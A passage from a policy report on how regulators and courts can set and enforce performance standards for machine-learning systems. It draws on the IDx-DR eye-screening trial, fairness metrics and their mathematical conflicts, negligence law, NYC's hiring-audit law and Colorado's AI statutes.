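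The same problem often arises when a regulator sets several requirements at once, even if it could enforce each one perfectly alone. The paper suggests that the regulator could either exclude mixtures of failing models, which also shuts out some companies that comply, or replace the requirements with one based on an average. A weighted average of accuracy for men and women would meet the mathematical condition, but a model could then make up for poor results on women with excellent results on men. This would often defeat the purpose of measuring the groups separately.

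The scheme also assumes that companies know how good their models are, act to maximise their expected profit and do not coordinate with one another. A company that expects investors to bear its losses might enter anyway. The test cases must resemble ordinary use, so the scheme would not stop a company from cheating as Volkswagen did.

The theorem's main limitation is that it takes the measure as given. A regulator can use it to determine whether a threshold on r is enforceable, but not whether r captures fairness or safety. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure could lend "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". Their work helps with thresholds and monitoring, but does not resolve the question of validity that Jacobs and Wallach raised.

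### A test for diabetic eye disease

In one medical case, the regulator had a valid measure and used it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors do not treat it in time. IDx-DR was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports that the patient should either see an eye specialist or return for another test in 12 months.

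*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial, so it could not change as results came in.

The outcome was detection of more than mild retinopathy. To determine who had it, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each patient's eyes and scanned the retina in cross-section. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images on an established severity scale, without seeing the software's results. The software had to classify patients the same way using fewer and simpler images.

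The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. A standard needs both, because software that referred everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. The thresholds, set before the trial began, were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. A regulator could instead have used the accuracy of doctors as the minimum.

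Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software identified 173 of them, or 87.4 per cent. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5 per cent. The trial had recruited extra patients who were likely to have the disease, and after adjusting for this the paper reports a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. It also reports that the software produced a result for 96.1 per cent of patients whose eyes the specialists could grade. This figure matters because a system could appear more accurate by giving no result for difficult pictures.

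The result was good, but the true sensitivity could be slightly below the threshold. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who took part, ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The independent grading and preset thresholds are especially valuable because the company that made the software paid for the trial, and its founder was the paper's lead author.

To predict the software's results, a clinic needs to know the base rate, the share of its patients who have the disease, as well as the software's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. At the rates observed in the trial, the software would find about 87 of them and miss 13, and would also refer about 95 people who did not have it. Slightly more than half of the referrals would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad an unnecessary appointment is compared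 with a missed case, which no trial can settle. The FDA could make that judgment because most people would accept some unnecessary appointments to prevent blindness.

### Measuring performance after release

The trial could not show whether the software would stay accurate if a clinic bought a different camera or began to serve an older population. In September 2025, seven years after authorising IDx-DR, the FDA was still gathering ideas about how to monitor AI devices in use. It published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, a request for public comment on which performance measures people use in practice, where the data come from, how they detect a decline and what size of change should prompt them to act. The request imposed no duties on manufacturers.

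The main difficulty with a screening test is that ordinary care does not produce the information that a trial does. Everyone in the IDx-DR trial had the specialists' examination, whatever the software's result. In a clinic, only patients with a positive result see an eye specialist. The clinic can therefore count false alarms, but it usually won't find patients the software wrongly cleared until a later test or until their sight deteriorates. A regulator could solve this by requiring a full examination for a random sample of patients with negative results. This would cost money but would give an estimate of the test's sensitivity in everyday use.

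### What made the measurement possible

The eye test did one task, and the FDA authorised it only for that task. Specialists had a shared scale for deciding the right answer, and earlier research had linked its grades to the risk of losing sight, so the grade was a good proxy for what patients care about. There were also enough patients with and without the disease to estimate both kinds of error. Singh and colleagues' bird experiment had the same advantages, with one classification to make, a known answer for every photograph and thousands of photographs.

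Other uses of machine learning come close to meeting these conditions. A bank's fraud detector makes one kind of decision millions of times, and investigators can eventually confirm or rule out fraud in most of the suspicious payments. A regulator could set limits on missed fraud and on blocked legitimate payments, provided the bank also investigated a sample of the payments its software approved.

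The hiring model also does one task, and a large employer may use it on thousands of applicants. But a firm never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, and experts have no equivalent of the retinal scale for judging who was qualified. A larger trial would only measure more precisely how closely the model agrees with managers' ratings, which may be biased.

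## The view that courts should judge each case in context

Some legal scholars argue that for certain outcomes nobody should set a general number in advance. For example, the acceptable gap between men's and women's chances of being hired may depend on the job, the pool of applicants and the employer's reasons, and a judge can weigh these only once there is a case to hear. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, want governments to set outcomes in advance, and Coglianese expects firms to set their own.

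### Equality law without a fixed threshold

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, find this approach in the European Union's equality law and call it "contextual equality". EU law forbids direct discrimination, or treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If a hiring model never sees applicants' sex, a sex discrimination claim over its decisions would usually be for indirect discrimination.

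The claimant must show that the practice causes a harm, that the harm falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The employer can then dispute the causal link, or argue that the practice serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. The size of a disparity therefore doesn't determine whether it is legal. As *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out, a court may rule against a system that looks fair on a chosen metric, or accept a disadvantage that the employer can justify.

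Courts also choose the comparison group. Wachter and colleagues discuss a job that Amazon advertises online. A court could consider everyone the advertisement might reach, only the people who applied, or only applicants who met the minimum requirements. This choice might change whether the model looks fair. The European Court of Justice once rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the rule in dispute applied to the whole of Germany.

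The Court also has no fixed threshold. It usually asks whether a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. One British rule allowed only people with two years' employment to claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women in the workforce qualified. The Court thought the difference too small to amount to indirect discrimination. The rule would have failed a test like the 95-in-100 hiring standard, because women qualified at about 89 per cent of the rate for men. The relative gap is larger among the people the rule excluded, who were 31.1 per cent of women and 22.6 per cent of men.

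In other cases the Court presumed discrimination, unless the employer could justify the treatment, where women made up 80, 87 or 87.9 per cent of the people affected. One of its advisers thought 60 per cent would probably be too low. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has lasted a long time, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted less when the victims belonged to a minority such as the Roma. Sometimes judges need no statistics. When a German rule favoured job applicants who had done military service, the Court found that this self-evidently disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

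Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is deliberate and worth keeping, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, the group and the history behind it. They also argue that software developers lack the democratic legitimacy to decide how much inequality is acceptable, a decision they make when they build a threshold into a model. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to firms, but a weaker one against a performance standard set by a regulator, since Wachter and colleagues say that regulators, like courts, have that legitimacy. Their objection to such a standard would have to be that one number cannot suit every case.

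Supporters of this view concede that the present system has serious drawbacks. Courts have used contradictory tests, and protection varies from country to country. Because the rules are vague, firms can choose whichever fairness metric makes their models look best. People have also tended to challenge practices that looked obviously wrong, such as worse terms for part-time workers. A model might instead disadvantage women through a pattern in browsing history that no judge would recognise, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software filtered out her application. According to a European Commission report described in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), few court cases have dealt directly with discrimination by algorithms, so there is little evidence of how well contextual judgment works in such cases.

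Wachter and colleagues therefore want every such case to start from the same statistical evidence. They recommend comparing a protected group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected, after allowing for a legitimate factor such as the department each person applied to. There would be no fixed pass mark, and a court would weigh the result with everything else. They thus accept a partial role for measurement. Firms and regulators could continuously monitor a shared measure, but courts would still decide the threshold and which factors are legitimate.

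### Negligence

Courts judge carelessness in a similar way. In many legal systems, people who cause harm through negligence must compensate the victim. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the victim of a car accident must prove under American law that the driver owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused damage. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) quotes an English court that in 1856 described negligence as doing what a "prudent and reasonable man would not do", or failing to do what a reasonable man would.

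*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains that the law demands neither extraordinary nor minimal care. Deciding what is reasonable is a judgment about how people ought to behave rather than a matter of counting. The duty is loosely specified but meant to be the same for everyone. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes it as an objective test of what a reasonable person could have done in similar circumstances.

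Judging each case in context suits machine learning mainly because nobody has to define the outcome beforehand. Coglianese and Crum note that a regulator need not know whether a language model's errors will come from its data, design, training or hardware, or specify the warning signs of an accident precisely enough to measure them. In their restaurant example, no official would have to foresee that the ordering system might answer a question about peanuts. If a customer fell ill, a court could ask whether a careful restaurant would have let the model answer.

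### The reasonable computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) make a more detailed proposal for automated cars. They suggest that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". Anyone hurt by its negligent driving could sue the manufacturer. Koopman (2023) summarises the work in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* and says that the model for the computer driver's behaviour should be a "reasonable driver", not an "average driver". The average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at their phones.

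Suppose an automated car hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The court would ask whether an attentive, sober person driving down that street would have slowed down in time. Jurors who drive could judge this without knowing anything about neural networks. If the victim instead had to prove that the product was defective, the trial might depend on the design of the software. Koopman would keep product liability for its usual role, because he thinks using it for everyday crashes could break the court system.

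The proposal would leave much existing law in place. A manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly to blame, and American states would continue to regulate driving while the federal government regulated equipment. Cars in which a human supervises the computer need extra rules, since a manufacturer could otherwise blame the human for a failure that nobody could have caught. Koopman would require effective monitoring of the driver's attention, and would expect the driver to step in only when it is reasonable to think the driver would know to.

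The reasonable-driver test can give a different result from an accident rate. A fleet might crash less often than human drivers and still, on one occasion, drive in a way that no careful person would. The victim would have a claim whatever the fleet's average. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving as only one of several conditions for safety, which include an overall reduction in risk and protection against shifting risk onto vulnerable people, so on their account liability complements measurement.

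### Objections and replies

Coglianese and Crum accept that liability must be part of any system for governing AI but doubt that it is enough. It applies only after somebody has suffered harm. Firms cannot be sure how a court will judge their conduct, which may weaken their incentive to take precautions. It may be unclear whether to sue the developer of a model, the supplier of its data, the firm that adapted it or the person who used it. Even when it is clear whom to sue, the victim may struggle to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the loss. Very strict liability, on the other hand, could discourage useful products.

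The threat of a lawsuit can make firms more careful before any harm occurs, but only if victims are likely to sue. An injured pedestrian knows that a car hit her, whereas a rejected job applicant has no similar way of knowing that a model treated her unfairly and would need data about other applicants to prove it. Liability is therefore a more promising substitute for a performance standard in road safety than in hiring. Legal uncertainty should shrink as courts decide more cases, though firms may replace their models faster than the case law builds up.

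Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), whose research Microsoft funded, raise a more basic difficulty in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Judges apply a loosely specified duty such as reasonable care by imagining themselves in the defendant's position and asking what they would have done. Reed and colleagues write that judges cannot do this for an AI's decisions. Where regulators can measure human and AI performance objectively, as in the analysis of medical scans, they could require AI to match human performance and raise the requirement as the technology improves. People might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists were scarce and the system made diagnosis much faster.

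Most activities have no agreed metric, and professionals judge one another's work. Reed and colleagues propose that AI used in these activities should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Doctors, for example, could then give evidence about a medical system. British law already sets a similar aim for automated vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

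Widen and Koopman largely answer the objection that a judge may be unable to imagine being a neural network, because their fallback is to ask only what a person would have done in its place. *Mind the Gaps* similarly argues that carelessness is a state of mind only humans can have, but that the law can hold people and machines to the same expectations of how a task should be done. Comparing a machine with a person works best when the machine has taken over a recognisable human job. It is less helpful for a hiring model that scores thousands of applicants, because each rejection might look like something a sensible recruiter would do even if the rejections together fell disproportionately on women.

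Reed and colleagues also explain why reasonable care is difficult to apply to AI agents, which choose their own way of reaching a goal. Negligence usually covers only foreseeable risks, and an agent's actions can surprise everyone involved. The developer knows the model's general weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the customer may not know those weaknesses. Liability can even discourage monitoring, because a firm that watches its system closely collects evidence that it knew of a problem, which makes it harder to plead ignorance.

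Regulators have sometimes refused to excuse an organisation because its system acted autonomously. Reed and colleagues describe a scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator held it responsible for deploying the system and using its results. This approach gives victims somebody to hold to account, but it does not ensure that the organisation could have understood or controlled the risk.

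Strict rules about outcomes can also become more flexible in practice. Data protection law and British financial regulation require firms to achieve stated outcomes and hold them responsible for failing, whatever the reason. But Reed and colleagues observe that regulators often treat firms leniently if they followed official guidance. The resulting duty is stricter than reasonable care but not absolute, so regulators who set outcomes may end up judging conduct much as courts do.

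### Liability law at the end of 2026

The European Union has tried to make claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. This discourages firms from hiding the records they have, but may not persuade them to keep better records.

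Courts must still use judgment under the directive, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depended on proving fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

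American law on automated driving is still unsettled. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, Widen and Koopman (2024) turned their proposal into definitions that legislatures could adopt, but a May 2026 Greenberg Traurig advisory reported that none had yet adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard. Some courts had imposed strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Missouri legislators considered bills covering both defective products and negligent operation, but the Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* called them premature. Utah's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026) cap awards for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, in product liability cases about automated driving.

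According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a discussion draft in the US Congress called the SAFE AI Act would reach beyond cars and make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so there would be a defendant in those cases. In early December 2026 the draft had one Republican backer and was not law.

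## Whether fairness can be reduced to a number

A regulator who wants a performance standard for the hiring model must choose a measure of fairness in advance, whereas a court can wait for a case before deciding how large a disparity is too large. *Fairness in machine learning*, an article from the Brookings Institution, reports more than twenty statistical criteria and no agreement among researchers on which to use. Most of the debate concerns four of them.

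### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the model selects or rejects each applicant, and somebody can find out who was qualified. The regulator could then calculate four rates for each group and require any of them to be equal across groups.

| Measure | What it is | Who might want it to be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of all applicants whom the model selects | People who think each group should get interviews in proportion to its applications |
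| True positive rate | The share of qualified applicants whom the model selects | Qualified applicants, who want the same chance whatever their group |
| False positive rate | The share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects | Unqualified applicants, who want mistakes in their favour to be equally common in every group |
| Precision | The share of selected applicants who are qualified | Interviewers, who want selection to mean the same thing for every candidate |

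The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants the model rejects, so it is 100 per cent minus the true positive rate. The 95-in-100 hiring standard comes closest to requiring equal true positive rates, with a small tolerance, because it compares qualified men with qualified women.

All four requirements sound reasonable, and a legislator might hope to impose them together. That is usually impossible.

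### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how the rates depend on one another. Suppose N people from one group apply and a share p of them, called the group's base rate, are qualified. The model selects pN × (1 − FNR) qualified people, where FNR is the false negative rate.

Precision, which Chouldechova calls positive predictive value or PPV, determines how many unqualified people the model selects as well. At a precision of 0.8, it selects one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. In general, it selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each qualified one. Multiplying this by the number of qualified people selected, and dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified people who applied, gives the false positive rate:

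FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two parts of the formula are the same for both. The first part depends only on the base rate, so if the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the model never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for an engineering job. Half of the men but only a fifth of the women are qualified, perhaps because fewer local women have had the chance to train. A model screens them with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both sexes.

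| | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 | |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 | |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 | |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 40 | |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 | |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | No |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | No |

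The model passes two tests and fails two. Its impact ratio, the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.4, so men are two and a half times as likely to get an interview. The firm could still truthfully advertise that qualified women do as well as qualified men.

Changing the model can equalise some measures of fairness but leaves others unequal. If the firm lowered the men's false positive rate to 5 per cent while keeping precision at 80 per cent, it would select only 125 men and miss 400 of the 500 who were qualified. If it instead used a model with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent for both sexes, half of the selected women would be unqualified, compared with a fifth of the selected men, and the impact ratio would still be only 0.64. Even a perfect model, which selected every qualified applicant and nobody else, would have an impact ratio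 of 0.4.

Chouldechova's paper grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova found both claims correct in the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so if high-risk labels were equally likely to be correct for both groups, the error rates had to differ.

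Part of the gap reflected other differences between the groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant failing to label as high-risk around 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

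Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 70 per cent of the people in the group with a score of 0.7 have the property being predicted. The average score of people who have the property must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who lack it. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

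Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately does not help much, because the model must then be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a firm could not avoid it by replacing the model with human recruiters.

### What a legislature can still choose

Each rate is well defined, and a legislature could require any one of them to be equal across groups. It could also require some of them to be equal together, as the hiring model does with precision and true positive rates. The theorems mean only that people who wanted a different measure will have a legitimate complaint, not that fairness is impossible to measure.

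Mathematics cannot determine which complaint matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure, and according to the Brookings article, the choice depends on the setting and on society's values. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can suit employment and university admissions, where the law may call for proportional representation, but are hard to justify in crime prediction. Legislatures make similar choices when they decide whose interests a law should protect.

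A legislature could also tolerate some difference between groups. If 45 per cent of the women in the example were qualified instead of 20 per cent, the same precision and false negative rate would produce a false positive rate of about 16 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men. The selection rates would be 45 and 50 per cent. The model would then pass on all four measures under a rule that accepted any rate at least four-fifths as high as the other group's. The conflict is severe only when base rates are far apart, which a regulator could check for each kind of job before writing a standard.

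### Biased labels and missing group data

A regulator who has chosen a measure still has to calculate it. Three of the four rates depend on labels that record who was qualified, and those labels may reflect the biases of the managers who supplied them.

Suppose that 400 of the women in the example were really qualified, but that managers like those who supplied the labels would have recognised only 200 of them. The model selects 160 of those 200, so its measured true positive rate for women is 80 per cent, the same as for men. But it selects only 200 women in total, so its real true positive rate for women is between 40 and 50 per cent. Here the impact ratio of 0.4 would be the better warning, because calculating it does not require knowing who is qualified.

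Chouldechova says COMPAS has the same problem, because records of reoffending leave out unsolved crimes. The paper cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will be wrong, and so will the comparison of errors.

Labels can also be missing, as with people a firm has turned away. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (2022) gives the example of a lender that refuses minority applicants without assessing them, so few of them appear in its training data.

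All four measures also require the regulator to know which group each person belongs to. Applicants may not want to give their ethnicity, and data protection law can restrict its use. The same article explains that an engineer needs a specific exception under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation to use data on ethnic origin or health, even to correct a bias. One exception is consent, but some lawyers doubt that job applicants can consent freely if they fear being rejected for refusing.

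### The four-fifths rule

The best-known attempt to set a number for fairness is the American four-fifths rule, which is much older than today's hiring software. Guidelines used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8 and the employer just passes.

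A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that an employer has broken the law. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". US law allows a claim for disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination in Europe. The employer can defend the practice as a business need, but the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need. The rule therefore combines a numerical trigger with the kind of contextual judgment that Wachter and colleagues favour.

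The rule is appealing largely because it is easy to monitor. An employer only has to count who applied and who was selected, without judging who deserved to be. But because the ratio ignores qualifications, it is a poor proxy for equal treatment of equally qualified people. The perfect model in the engineering example would fail the rule, while a model that chose men carefully and women at random could pass it.

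The ratio is also unreliable when few people apply. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer selects five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

An employer that treated the trigger as a pass mark could do some harm. In the engineering example, the firm would have to select 400 women to reach 0.8 without selecting fewer men, but only 200 women are qualified. If it kept selecting 200 women, it would have to cut the number of men to 250, rejecting at least 250 qualified men. The firm would do better to defend its model as a business need, or to look for another model that finds qualified people with less disparity. But a cautious firm may adjust its numbers rather than risk an investigation.

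### New York City's bias audits

New York City adopted the impact ratio for hiring software but left out the threshold. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

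Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the audited tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law therefore mandates disclosure rather than setting a performance standard. Its supporters expected job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to want fairer ones.

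For tools that give applicants a score, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median. This can be badly misleading. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but 16 of the top 20 scores belong to men. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, but if the employer interviewed only the top 20 applicants, the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

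The data may also have little connection to an employer's actual decisions. Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data from the company that publishes it. If there are too few records, they may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, and such scores will usually look fair however biased the tool is.

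Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 from 44 published reports. About 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

An earlier study found more favourable results, with about 96 per cent of the impact ratios it collected above 0.8. The difference comes partly from what each study counted. One audit reports many ratios, and if an audit had 20, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56 per cent. A law with a pass mark would need to specify whether one low ratio fails the whole tool, and how to treat groups with very few applicants. Local Law 144 allows auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

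Missing group data caused even more uncertainty. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If that group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are missing, its true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

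s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and half the men, giving an impact ratio of 0.8. If 50 more applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 per cent, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. On the same assumption, 70 per cent of the impact ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

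For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, so the investigators could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law.

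Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the damages might exceed the city's penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The published audits therefore probably come disproportionately from employers with good results.

New York City did little to find out what the other employers were doing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached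 the right department.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits. The city declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. This is a serious gap, since applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. Enforcement may still improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff, though the report concerned the department's work in general.

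Local Law 144 is a poor test of whether a fairness standard could work, because the city never set a threshold. The law's measure often failed to describe what employers did, and monitoring was very weak. The law does show that even a simple ratio needs detailed rules about data, groups and scope.

### Colorado's insurance tests and AI Act

In September 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator circulated a draft rule on testing for life insurers that was closer to a performance standard. It followed a 2021 state law that bans insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Life insurers seldom know their customers' race, so under the draft they would estimate it from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5 per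 cent in price, would have to investigate which variables were responsible.

The draft included a measure and a threshold, and it dealt with missing data on race by estimating race from surnames and addresses. This estimate was its weak point, because a surname and an address identify some people's ethnicity poorly. If an insurer puts many people in the wrong group, a real gap may look smaller than it is. Crossing the threshold would have led to further tests rather than automatic failure, much as under the four-fifths rule. The rule Colorado adopted for life insurers in 2023 was about governance, which makes it management-based regulation.

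The state's broader AI law, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, had no comparable number. It imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in "high risk" systems, including those that make important decisions about people. This standard was loosely specified and supported by management duties such as impact assessments. It was never tested in practice because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect.

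Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also removes the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), which attributes the change to worries about overregulation. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told CBS News that the old one had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

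The new law requires transparency and documentation for automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and it gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) add that it makes special provision for insurers and voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory use of these tools to someone else. Existing discrimination law therefore still matters, but the AI law no longer sets an outcome of its own. The 2024 Act stated an outcome in words but set no measure or threshold, and it lost political support before monitoring could begin.

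### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the idea behind the four-fifths rule. The order could not abolish disparate-impact claims in employment, because Congress had written them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Workers can still sue, but they are less likely to get federal help.

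In June 2026 the Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026) reported the office's objection that the guidelines allowed liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer probably intended, and so pushed employers to take race into account. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* also reported the department's complaint that the guidelines pressured employers over hiring and promotion.

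The engineering example partly supports this objection, since the quickest way to raise a low ratio is to treat the groups differently. But the guidelines did not require employers to do that, and an employer with a low ratio could defend its practice. Banning only intentional discrimination would do little about a hiring model that had learned a bias from old ratings without anyone intending it.

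The office proposed three limits on disparate-impact claims. Employers would have to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify a less harmful alternative that worked equally well. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and an employer could argue that a hiring model deserves the same presumption. The opinion does not bind the courts, but if they adopted its reasoning, the impact ratio of 0.4 in the example would count for much less, because courts would ask how likely it was that the employer meant to discriminate.

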